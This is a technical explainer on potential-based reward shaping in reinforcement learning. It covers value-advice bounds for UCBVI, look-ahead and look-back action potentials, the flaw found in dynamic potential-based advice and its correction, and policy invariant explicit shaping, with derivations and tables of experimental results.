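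The advice is a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value of each state, together with a factor β of at least 1 such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for every state. The modified algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, makes two changes. It replaces L in the bonus with a quantity based on βṼ for the possible next states, and it never lets the estimated value of a state rise above βṼ(s). The influence of Ṽ on the bonus fades as the agent gains experience, but the upper limit on the values is permanent.

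An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end. The optimal value at the start is 0.9, and βṼ gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the value of going right. After enough attempts to go right, the agent's estimate for that action falls below 0.9 and it stops trying, so it never needs to explore the states it can reach only by going right. The number of attempts is at most proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.5. A gap of 0.05 could take a hundred times as many attempts.

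Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the main part of the regret over T episodes is at most proportional to

Lβ × max Ṽ × √(remaining states × actions × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. A further part covers the cost of ruling states out and grows only logarithmically with T. Ruling out half the states reduces the main part by about 30%, and ruling out 99% of them reduces it tenfold. Golowich and Moitra's predictions of action values can reduce the number of actions to consider, but Gupta and colleagues note that the regret still grows with the total number of states.

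A larger β can compensate for a guess that is too low, but it weakens the bound and rules out fewer states. If the designer does not know β, the algorithm can choose among several candidates during training. The guarantee then requires the largest candidate to be valid, and the bound contains the square of a task-dependent constant, which can cancel much of the benefit.

No β can correct a guess of 0 for a state whose true value is positive. If such a state lies on the only route to the main reward, the upper limit keeps its estimated value at 0 even after the agent has found that reward. The regret bound no longer applies, and the agent can settle permanently for a smaller reward elsewhere. A guess that is much too high is safer because it rules out little, so the agent still explores.

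Gupta and colleagues tested UCBVI-Shaped in small mazes, making the guess Ṽ by multiplying V* by random factors. The algorithm had lower regret than UCBVI, and the upper limit on values usually helped more than the change to the bonus. The gain was larger in a double corridor, where the advice could rule out one side, than in a single corridor. Adding random noise to Ṽ, with a variance of up to 1, increased regret, but the algorithm still did better than without advice. In another test with misleading advice, UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal, while adding Ṽ directly to the reward left the agent stuck. However, the main experiments averaged only three runs, and random noise around V* is milder than advice that consistently points the wrong way.

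The remaining difficulty is finding a Ṽ that meets the condition. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, calculate upper and lower bounds on V* from recorded data, adding a margin for uncertainty to the upper bound and subtracting one from the lower. The upper bound limits the agent's estimates, and the distance between the two bounds helps set the exploration bonus. In experiments on small tasks, their method had substantially lower regret than both UCBVI and Gupta and colleagues' method. Instead of assuming that the advice is good, the method assumes that the policy that produced the data had a positive chance of reaching every state. With enough such data from the same task, both bounds hold with a probability that the designer can choose in advance.

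## Advice about actions through look-ahead and look-back potentials

A state potential Φ(s) describes how good it is to be in a state, but people often know what to do, such as "push the cart the way the pole is leaning", without knowing what each state is worth. Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so it can favour an action only through the states that action leads to. To express the cart-pole rule as a state potential, a designer must know where each push leads. If two actions lead to the same state, no state potential can favour one over the other.

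Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too. They turn Φ(s, a) into a shaping reward in two ways. Look-ahead advice compares the current action with the next one:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-back advice compares it with the previous one, written here as a₋ in state s₋:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

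Wiewiora and colleagues use theory and experiments to argue that whether look-ahead or look-back advice is better depends on the properties of the potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) points out that their formal framework covers only look-ahead advice.

### Why look-ahead advice needs a correction

Suppose that an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. The discounted look-ahead rewards telescope as they do for a state potential and leave only −Φ(s, a), so

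Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

A state potential lowers the value of all actions in s by the same amount. Here the reduction is largest for the actions that the adviser recommends most strongly, so an agent that picks the highest Q′ is biased against the advice. Biased greedy selection adds the potential back before choosing:

π(s) = argmax_a [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

In the four-cell grid, suppose the adviser recommends moving from a middle cell to the goal and sets Φ = 2 for that move and 0 for all others. The move earns 1 from the task and −2 from shaping, so its shaped value is −1. Going back to S has a shaped value of at least 0. An agent that chooses by Q′ alone therefore never enters the goal, although the advice is right. With biased greedy selection, moving to the goal scores −1 + 2 = 1 and going back scores at most 0.09.

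The correction also gives a short proof that the learner ends up with the right policy. Write U for Q′ + Φ. The Sarsa error with look-ahead advice is

r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γU(s′, a′) − U(s, a)

This is the error of an unshaped learner whose values are U. For Q-learning, the same holds if a′ is the action with the highest U in s′. A learner with a table of values therefore behaves exactly as if it had no shaping reward and started with Φ(s, a) added to each action's value. It converges to an optimal policy whenever the unshaped learner would. As with state potentials, the designer could set those starting values instead.

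### An advised action that earns −1

Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example of why look-ahead rewards are awkward for a designer. An expert wants to encourage action a in state s, so she sets Φ(s, a) = 1 and leaves all other potentials at 0. Without discounting, an agent that follows the advice and then does anything else receives a look-ahead reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for following it. The table also lists the neighbouring steps and the look-back rewards for the same potential.

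| Step | Look-ahead reward | Look-back reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advised action | 1 | 0 |
| The advised action | −1 | 1 |
| After the advised action | 0 | −1 |

Look-ahead advice rewards the agent on the step before it takes an advised action and penalizes it on the step when it takes that action. The expert could prevent the penalty by also giving potentials to the actions that follow, but she would have to know where the advised action leads.

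The reward in the example differs from the one the expert intended, but the full 2003 method can still favor the advised action because biased greedy selection adds the 1 back. If all values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the advised action begins with a score of 1. Trying it once, with no task reward, lowers the score to 0.9, so the agent still prefers it. Without biased greedy selection, the score falls from 0 to −0.1 and the agent prefers other actions.

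A cart-pole experiment in the same paper shows how badly such rewards can go wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues set Φ to 0.1 for a push in the direction of the pole's lean and 0 for other pushes. They call this "myopic" shaping and describe it as closest to look-ahead advice. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The results are averages over 50 runs of 100 episodes each.

| Learner | γ | Steps per episode, whole run | Steps per episode, last tenth |
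|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.8 | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Myopic shaping | 0.99 | 3,963 | 8,618 |
| Myopic shaping | 0.8 | 66 | 80 |
| Advice added directly to the reward | 0.99 | 6,821 | 9,511 |
| Advice added directly to the reward | 0.8 | 3,405 | 6,357 |

At γ = 0.8, sensible advice left the agent unable to balance the pole. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe ordinary ε-greedy selection and do not mention adding Φ back for this learner, which may explain the failure. The only task reward is a penalty for dropping the pole, and at γ = 0.8 a penalty ten steps away counts for about a tenth as much. The 0.1 subtracted from every advised push could easily outweigh that discounted penalty. The direct bonus did well partly because a reward loop does little harm in a task where the aim is to keep the pole balanced.

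### What look-back advice does and does not preserve

Look-back advice rewards the recommended action at once and takes the reward back on the next step. From the current step onwards, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

−Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

The agent has already taken the previous action, so its current choice cannot change this amount. This is the argument for using plain greedy selection with look-back advice. It requires that, under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the average over previous steps depends on s and not on a. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) and later work on policy gradients prove this.

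However, the reward now depends on the previous state and action, which the current state does not include. If the designer adds them to the state, look-back advice becomes ordinary potential-based shaping with the potential Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, and exact policy invariance follows from the 1999 theorem. Adding them also makes the table of values much larger. A learner that keeps only Q(s, a) has no such guarantee, and a small example shows that it can settle on the wrong action.

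Suppose an agent chooses between two doors that open into the same corridor, where a single move ends the episode. The left door gives a task reward of 0 and the right door gives 0.5, with no discounting. A bad adviser sets Φ = 1 for the left door and 0 for everything else. An agent that goes left receives shaping rewards of 1 at the door and −1 in the corridor, which total 0, so the right door is still better over the whole episode.

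Sarsa and Q-learning store one value for the corridor move, whichever door the agent used. If the agent goes left 95% of the time, that value settles near −0.95. The left door then appears to be worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the right door 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the agent keeps going left however long it trains. Look-ahead advice with biased greedy selection gives the correct scores here, 0 for the left door and 0.5 for the right.

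A learner that updates from the total reward of each episode avoids this mistake. But the advice cancels out in that total before the learner can use it, just as state potentials cancel when the agent adds up rewards over many steps.

Another problem arises when an episode ends. The agent receives Φ for its last action and no later step subtracts it, so the choice of last action can change the total reward. Setting the potential of that action to 0 solves this, for the same reason that a state potential must be 0 where an episode ends.

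### Learners that adjust a policy directly

Biased greedy selection requires the agent to compare the values of all its actions. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy that chooses at random among actions, raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. The direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = E[G × ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the expected return of the policy and G is the return that followed action a. Subtracting a number that depends only on s from G leaves the average direction unchanged, but subtracting Φ(s, a) does not. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, show that look-ahead advice therefore biases the gradient. In REINFORCE, which waits for the return of the whole episode, removing the bias also removes the advice.

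Their solution uses an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates state values and the actor adjusts the policy. The critic learns from the shaped reward. For look-ahead advice, the actor adds Φ(s, a) back to the critic's error before each update. For look-back advice, it adds nothing, because the average previous potential depends only on s.

For look-ahead advice, Xiao and colleagues prove that wherever the algorithm converges, the size of the gradient of the original return is at most a constant times the critic's error. With a perfect critic, no small change to the policy would improve the return to first order, although a very different policy might be better. The proof assumes that the critic's estimate is linear in its parameters and that the actor learns more slowly than the critic. Xiao and colleagues state that the proof for look-back advice is similar, but the example with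 two doors casts doubt on this. A critic whose only input is the corridor assigns it the same average value after either door, so the actor keeps shifting towards the left door.

The look-ahead correction has a cost as well. After it, the actor learns from

r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV′(s′)

where V′ is the critic's estimate. The potential of the action just taken has disappeared, so the advice no longer favours that action directly. It can only draw the agent towards states where its policy tends to choose advised actions, and only until the critic has adjusted. After that, the advice adds nothing but noise.

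### Tests of the two forms

Xiao and colleagues compared the two forms in a 10 by 10 grid and on a version of the Mountain Car task. In the grid, a puddle blocks one row, and the agent can cross it only by jumping, which works one time in five. Each action costs 0.05, and the goal gives 1,000. Two cells next to the goal look identical to the agent. The agent always starts in the same corner, so a policy that always takes a route through just one of these cells could be optimal, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that any optimal policy must sometimes choose at random.

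The action potential was large for actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, and its average was the same in each state. The state potential used for comparison was higher beyond the puddle than before it. With look-back advice, the agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The state potential helped slightly. Look-ahead advice sped up the first few episodes, but the agent still needed about as many episodes to learn to reach the goal as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen next action made good current actions look bad.

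In Mountain Car, the agent received a reward of 100 at the goal and was penalized for the force it used, so it could avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The state potential was the car's horizontal position. The action potential was 1 when the car pushed in the direction it was already moving and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the agent learned to reach the goal.

| Advice | Runs that succeeded |
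|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| State potential | 20% |
| Look-ahead | 40% |
| Look-back | 100% |

Look-ahead and look-back advice used the same potential, so this is strong evidence that look-back advice works better in this task. The comparison with the state potential is less informative because that potential is based on position, which is poor advice for a car that must first back away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko's state potential, the car's speed, also rewards building momentum.

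Look-back advice may have worked so well partly because its bonus didn't cancel completely. Different combinations of speed and force can bring the car to the same state, so the critic's estimate can't depend on whether the last push followed the advice. As with the two doors, some of the bonus for following the advice can remain, which helps when the advice is good.

*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extended the approach to several agents learning together, in three simulated tasks such as chasing faster prey. The potential rewarded closeness to a target and penalized actions that pointed away from it. The paper used look-back advice for this action-dependent potential because the stored experience did not include the next action, and noisy estimates of that action could make the agents' rewards oscillate. Agents with shaping advice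 learned faster and obtained higher rewards than agents with only the sparse task reward.

### When the advice is wrong

All these experiments used advice that favoured useful actions. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, came closer to testing bad advice by learning Φ(s, a) from flawed demonstrations. One version of their potential is

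Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε)

where p measures how common a combination of state and action is in the demonstrations, c sets the strength of the advice, and ε is a small constant. They used it as look-ahead advice with TD3, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. In simulations and on a robot arm, they report faster learning and no lasting bias from suboptimal or noisy demonstrations. The absence of bias depends on an accurate Q′ and a policy that really maximizes Q′ + Φ, which a neural network achieves only approximately. Flawed demonstrations are also milder than advice that consistently recommends the wrong action.

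For a learner with a table, look-ahead advice is equivalent to a change in starting values, so we can estimate how long wrong advice takes to correct. Suppose four actions all have true values near 0 and start at 0, and the adviser gives a slightly inferior one a potential of 10. With the learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1 used earlier, an error of this size takes about 44 updates to correct. The agent chooses the overrated action on 92.5% of its visits to the state, so the 44 updates take about 48 visits. If the adviser instead gives that action 0 and the other three −10, the initial ranking is the same, but the agent tries each of the better actions on only 2.5% of its visits, so 44 updates of one of them take about 1,760 visits. A designer who is unsure of the advice should therefore raise the potential of recommended actions instead of lowering that of the others. The logarithmic potential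 of Wu and colleagues does the opposite when ε is small, because it gives very low values to actions that the demonstrators never took.

With biased greedy selection, look-ahead advice leads a convergent tabular learner to an optimal policy and lets it eventually recover from any fixed, bounded potential, though this guarantee gives no single limit on the delay for all potentials. Look-back advice sped up learning more in the experiments, but a learner that ignores the previous step can follow bad advice forever. Neither form removes the original delayed reward, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that learning can still take exponentially long.

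## Dynamic potential-based advice, its flaw and its correction

A designer who uses look-ahead advice still has to turn each recommendation into a potential, and the obvious choice, Φ = 1 for a recommended action, penalizes the agent on the step when it follows the recommendation. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to state the reward directly, such as 1 for every move right or down, and have a program find a potential that produces it. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), learns this potential while the agent trains. In the long run, DPBA has the same effect as adding the advice to the task reward, so the advice can change the optimal policy, although Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that it never would.

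### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem covers only fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the agent learns. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential at the time the agent arrives in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential at the time it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it loses exactly the potential it gained on entering, even if the designer has changed that state's potential in the meantime. From time t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards are

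[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)] + … = −Φₜ(sₜ)

As with fixed potentials, all terms except the first cancel. The value of every action in s changes by −Φₜ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. Bahrpeyma adds the usual conditions that the potentials must be bounded and the terminal potential should be zero.

The shaping reward depends on when each potential is evaluated. Suppose there is no discounting and a state's potential falls from 10 to 4 while the agent is in it. With the correct formula, the agent gains 10 on entering and loses 10 on leaving. If the program instead uses the newest potential for both states in each step, the agent gains 10 but loses only 4. It keeps a reward of 6 for passing through that state, and such a reward can change which route is best.

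Devlin and Kudenko found that agents can learn the shortest route through a maze even if their shaping reward never converges. Some researchers had argued that an agent cannot converge before its shaping reward does. The shortest route took 41 steps, each step had a reward of −1, and the goal gave 100. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on average favoured moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

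Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting starting values, because starting values can't reflect later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that once the potential has changed, an agent with shaping and an agent with matching starting values can rank the actions in a state differently. In a single-agent task, this difference affects how the agents explore but not the policy they both converge to.

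The theorem also requires care with algorithms that store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that the potentials no longer cancel if the program keeps the old potential of the state the agent left but updates the potential of the state it entered. Recalculating both with the current potential gives ordinary potential-based shaping, but the shaped task then changes as the potential changes.

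### How DPBA turns advice into a potential

DPBA combines a changing potential with look-ahead advice, so Φ depends on both the state and the action. R†(s, a) is the expert's advice reward. The program keeps two tables, Q′ for the values the agent acts on and Φ for the potential, and usually starts both at zero. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the task reward r, arrives in s′ and picks its next action a′.
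2. The program calculates a temporal-difference error for the potential: δ^Φ = −R†(s, a) + γΦₜ(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).
3. It adds βδ^Φ to Φ(s, a), where β is the potential's own learning rate. The result is the new table Φₜ₊₁.
4. It gives the agent the shaping reward F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).
5. The agent updates Q′(s, a) with Sarsa, using r + F as the reward.

Φ is thus an action-value table for a second task, in which the reward is the advice with its sign reversed. The minus sign makes the shaping reward come out right. Once the potential has settled in a deterministic task, its error is zero, so

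Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and therefore

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

For example, if the agent receives advice of 1 on every step forever and γ = 0.9, Φ settles at −10. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as the expert intended.

If transitions or action choices are random, the shaping reward on a single step also contains a term that averages zero, γ times the difference between Φ(s′, a′) and its average. Because Φ is the negative of the advice still to come, this term is positive when the agent reaches a state and action with less future advice than average. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead interpret it as encouragement for transitions that turn out better than expected.

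Harutyunyan and colleagues require the potential Φ to be learned faster than Q′, with the ratio α/β shrinking to zero, so that Φ settles while the agent is still learning. They need this condition only to show that F comes to match the advice, not for their claim of policy invariance.

### The original experiments

The first test used the 20 by 20 grid and the advice to move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran 50 agents of each kind for 100 episodes, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. Agents with the advice added directly to the reward got worse over time because they found loops that let them keep collecting the advice reward. DPBA agents given the same advice learned to reach the goal much faster than agents without advice.

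Harutyunyan and colleagues left out an obvious comparison, a fixed potential that rises with each step right or down (Φ = x + y), because it requires knowledge about states instead of actions. They acknowledge that it does better than DPBA at the start, since the program doesn't have to learn it.

The second test was the cart-pole experiment in which myopic look-ahead shaping failed at γ = 0.8. It covered five methods: no shaping, direct addition, myopic look-ahead shaping, DPBA, and a fixed potential that fell with the square of the pole's angle. Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor separately for each method and also compared all five at γ = 0.8, the best setting for the agent without shaping. The table gives the average number of steps per episode over the whole run.

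| Method | Tuned γ | Steps at tuned γ | Steps at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.8 | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Myopic shaping | 0.99 | 3,963 | 66 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Potential based on angle | 0.99 | 8,292 | 2,118 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,181 | 5,228 |

DPBA did best in both comparisons and balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. Much of its lead over the angle potential came from the early episodes. In the last tenth of training, their averages at the tuned discount factors were 9,982 and 9,860.

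The tuned discount factor of 0.4 is very low. It shrinks the penalty for dropping the pole ten steps later to about 0.0001 of its full size, so the agent must have learned mostly from the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that an agent with informative immediate rewards has less need to look ahead, and that a lower γ gives more stable estimates of Φ. This is reasonable if the advice is good, but it also means the task reward can do little to correct bad advice.

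Later experiments confirmed that DPBA can help. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the grid test and ran a different version of cart-pole, in which episodes last at most 200 steps and also end if the cart leaves the track. DPBA learned faster than plain Sarsa in both. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) used DPBA with PPO in two cart-pole tasks with helpful advice. In the task with two discrete actions, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps out of 200, while the methods with advice all came close to 200. In the task with continuous actions, the gap was small. Adding the advice directly to the reward also worked in these tasks, so the results could not show whether DPBA protects the optimal policy better.

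### The potential that has to be added back

Harutyunyan and colleagues extended biased greedy selection, which adds the potential back before the agent compares actions, to changing potentials. They summed the shaping rewards from the start of training and obtained

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a)

If Φ starts at zero for every state and action, there is nothing to add back, so the agent can choose the action with the highest Q′.

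Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in this step. Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the DPBA paper, is also one of the authors of the correction. The sum leaves −Φ₀ only for the first state and action of training. For an action the agent takes at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves the potential of that moment:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

An agent that compares actions by Q′ alone therefore has a bias of −Φₜ(s, a), whatever the initial potential was. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof had already expressed the bias using the potential at the current time. The bias was harmless there because their potential depended only on the state, so it shifted the values of all actions in that state equally. In DPBA the potential also depends on the action, so the shift can change which action has the highest value.

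The same conclusion also follows more directly from the converged potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that once Φ has converged, the expected shaping reward equals the advice. The agent therefore trains on R + R†, as if the designer had added the advice directly. An arbitrary R† can change the optimal policy, so DPBA cannot both reproduce arbitrary advice and preserve the optimal policy of an agent that acts on Q′. The 2015 paper presents both properties as its main results.

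The bad expert in the four-cell grid, who rewards moves back to S, shows how this works. Suppose that γ = 0.3 and that the agent has settled into shuttling between a middle cell and S. The advice is then worth 1.10 from the middle cell, so Φ is −1.10 for moving back to S. For moving from S to the middle cell it is 0.3 × (−1.10) = −0.33. The shaping reward for moving back is

0.3 × (−0.33) + 1.10 = 1

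and the shaping reward for leaving S is 0.3 × (−1.10) + 0.33 = 0. These are exactly the expert's rewards. In the middle cell, Q′ is 1.10 for moving back and 1.00 for entering the goal, so the agent keeps shuttling. Adding the current potential to both gives 0 and 1.00, and the goal wins.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. They trained Sarsa agents in the four-cell grid with the bad expert and averaged the results over 50 runs. The DPBA agents did not converge to the optimal policy. To check whether too little exploration was the cause, they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, reducing it to zero during training each time, but the DPBA agents still did not converge to the optimal policy.

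DPBA therefore does not guarantee that an agent will recover from bad advice, even eventually. Bahrpeyma classifies shaping methods by the strongest guarantee that survives later criticism, and moves DPBA from the highest class, methods that preserve the optimum exactly, to the lowest, methods supported only by experiments.

### Why the experiments did not reveal the flaw

Behboudian and colleagues say nobody had noticed the failure because the original paper did not test whether advice could make the agent converge to a worse policy. Both of its tasks used advice that most people would call good. In cart-pole, even advice added directly to the reward does little harm.

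The grid needs further explanation, because the same advice trapped the agents that received it directly. At γ = 0.99, going straight from the start to the goal earns about 32 from the advice, plus less than 1 for reaching the goal. Alternating right and left steps forever earns about 50. If Φ had converged, the DPBA agents should also have preferred the loop.

The likely reason is that 100 episodes were too few for Φ to converge. This is an inference from the formulas and the published settings, and neither paper reports a test of it. Suppose that an agent walks into the right-hand wall again and again and stays in the same cell. The advice for each attempt is 1, and with β = 0.1 the potential after n attempts is

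Φ = −100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The shaping reward is −0.099 for the first attempt, stays negative for the first 95 attempts, and approaches 1 only after several thousand. Alternating steps right and left similarly gives a net loss in shaping reward for about the first 50 rounds. An agent that tries such a loop early in training therefore has an incentive to leave it, while an agent with direct advice receives the full reward from the first round.

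The same delay may have contributed to the speed-up. After the agent has tried an advised move a few times, its potential is negative, while untried moves still have a potential of 0. If the agent makes the familiar move and then picks an untried one, its shaping reward is 0 − Φ(s, a), which is positive. If it makes an untried, unadvised move and then picks a familiar one with a negative potential, its shaping reward is negative. Early in training, DPBA rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar parts of the grid. Advice of 1 for every action, which contains no information, would have a similar effect. Some of the gain in the grid may therefore have come from better exploration rather than from the advice about direction.

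In cart-pole, the potential had more opportunity to converge, because episodes could last 10,000 steps and a potential converges quickly at γ = 0.4. The agent would then have been training on roughly the task reward plus the advice, and it balanced the pole well because following the advice balances the pole. However, DPBA is equivalent to direct addition only after convergence. The two methods clearly differed during training, since direct addition did best at γ = 0.99.

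### The correction and its cost

The correction follows from the formula for the bias. The agent learns Q′ as before but chooses the action with the highest

Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)

using the current potential. With this change, the agents in the four-cell grid did converge to the optimal policy under the bad expert. The corrected method thus achieves the first goal, and in this test it also recovered from bad advice.

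The corrected method did not meet the remaining goal of faster learning from advice. When Behboudian and colleagues switched to the good expert, the corrected agents eventually found the optimal policy but learned more slowly than agents without advice. The method did not speed up learning in the 20 by 20 grid or in cart-pole either.

Behboudian and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a mismatch between old and new potentials. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the agent's past shaping rewards used potentials closer to zero than the latest one. To correct for shaping, the agent adds the latest potential when it chooses an action. This subtracts more from the values of advised actions than the shaping rewards have added so far, making the agent less likely to choose them.

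A short derivation makes this exact. Write U for the score the agent acts on, Q′ + Φ. One step of training changes Q′(s, a) by

α[r + γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a) + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)]

The step changes the potential of only one pair, (s, a). If the next pair (s′, a′) is a different one, Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′) equals Φₜ(s′, a′), and the change in Q′ simplifies to

α[r + γU(s′, a′) − U(s, a)]

This is the ordinary Sarsa update for an agent without shaping whose values are U. But Φ(s, a) has also changed, by βδ^Φ, and it is part of U. Altogether,

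U(s, a) ← U(s, a) + α[r + γU(s′, a′) − U(s, a)] + βδ^Φ

(If the agent stays in place and repeats its action, the last term is slightly larger, (1 + αγ)βδ^Φ.) The shaping reward cancels out, so the agent learns as if it had no advice, except for the disturbance βδ^Φ. When Φ is zero, the error δ^Φ for an advised action is −R†(s, a), so the first time the agent takes an advised action, that action's score falls by β times the advice. For an action without advice, the disturbance starts at zero.

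Look-ahead advice with a fixed potential has no such disturbance and gives recommended actions a higher score from the beginning. The corrected form of DPBA loses this advantage because it initializes Φ to zero, so the advice can affect the agent's choices only through the disturbance, which initially has the wrong sign.

The four-cell grid with the good expert shows how long the effect can last. The table shows how the score of the move from S to a middle cell changes, assuming the agent then moves to the goal each time. All three agents have α = 0.2, and the two with advice have β = 0.1, the rates that Behboudian and colleagues selected for the corrected method in this test. The figures are calculated from the update rules, not measured in experiments.

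| Times tried | Sarsa without advice | DPBA | Corrected DPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| 17 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| In the limit | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.30 |

Walking into a wall has no advice, and its score starts at 0 and stays close to 0, so the corrected agent prefers the wall after one successful trip through each middle cell. It then has to leave S by exploring repeatedly before the score of the right move recovers, and the score turns positive only on the 17th attempt. The agent without advice ranks the right move above the wall after two attempts. Uncorrected DPBA raises the right move's score fastest, but towards 1.60, the value of the move when the designer adds the advice to the reward.

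The corrected agent has a lot to unlearn, because the disturbances to an action's score add up to the whole change in its potential. For the move out of S, they total −1.3, while the move's true value is only 0.3. In the 20 by 20 grid, if the agent settles into going straight to the goal, they total about −32 for its first move, which has a true value of about 0.7. Sarsa has to correct all of this through its ordinary updates. The condition that Φ should learn faster than Q′ makes this harder, because the disturbance then arrives faster than the agent can correct it. This may be why tuning led to such a small β for the corrected method in that grid. Behboudian and colleagues report 0.01, a tenth of the original setting, although this number is not among the values they list as tried.

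The derivation also implies that, early in training, the corrected method discourages whichever moves the advice recommends, right or wrong. This helps when the advice is bad. When the bad expert rewards the move back to S, the disturbance lowers that move's score, which makes the goal relatively more attractive. The result with the bad expert is therefore only weak evidence that the corrected method copes well with bad advice in general.

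In a deterministic task with a settled policy, δ^Φ shrinks to zero and the corrected agent eventually learns like plain Sarsa. If outcomes are random, the error averages zero, but individual errors keep disturbing the scores when β is constant. The proof that the correct actions have the highest Q′ + Φₜ applies to exact values. An agent with estimated values converges only if the disturbance also fades, which requires β to decrease over time.

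One possible repair is to learn Φ from R† instead of −R†. The invariance argument holds for any bounded potential, so the agent could still act on Q′ + Φₜ, and the first disturbance would now raise the scores of advised actions. The shaping reward would then match the negative of the advice, which the choice rule would have to cancel when the agent chooses an action. Behboudian and colleagues' policy invariant explicit shaping is simpler because it leaves the task reward unchanged and applies the advice directly to the choice of action.

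## Policy invariant explicit shaping, or advice that biases actions and fades

Behboudian and colleagues introduced policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) in the same paper as the correction to DPBA. PIES keeps the advice in a separate table that affects only the choice of action, and the table's weight falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes.

### The algorithm

The agent has two tables, Q for the task and Φ for the advice, and a weight ξ that starts at 1. Each training step goes as follows.

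1. With probability ε, the agent picks a random action. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).
2. The program updates Q(s, a) with Sarsa, using only the task reward.
3. It updates Φ(s, a) in the same way, with its own learning rate β and the negated advice −R†(s, a) as the reward.

After each episode, the program lowers the weight ξ by 1/C until the weight reaches zero. The weight in episode e is therefore 1 − (e − 1)/C or zero, whichever is higher. With C = 5, the weights in the first five episodes are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the advice has no influence from the sixth episode on.

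The two minus signs are left over from DPBA, and they cancel. The term −Φ(s, a) estimates the discounted advice the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and continues as usual. Behboudian and colleagues also give a version without the minus signs, in which Φ is learned from R† and the agent maximizes Q + ξΦ. Its pseudo-code stops updating Φ once ξ is zero.

### Why the advice must fade

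PIES leaves the reward alone, but at a constant weight it acts much like an agent that receives the advice as reward. Suppose that both tables use the learning rate α, and write W for the score Q − ξΦ. Adding the two updates gives

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + α[r + ξR† + γW(s′, a′) − W(s, a)]

This is the Sarsa update for an agent that trains on R + ξR†. With equal learning rates, a PIES agent in its first episode therefore behaves exactly as if the designer had added the advice to the reward. If ξ stayed at 1, bad advice could trap the agent in the same loops. With different learning rates, the scores change at a different pace but approach the same values for any given policy.

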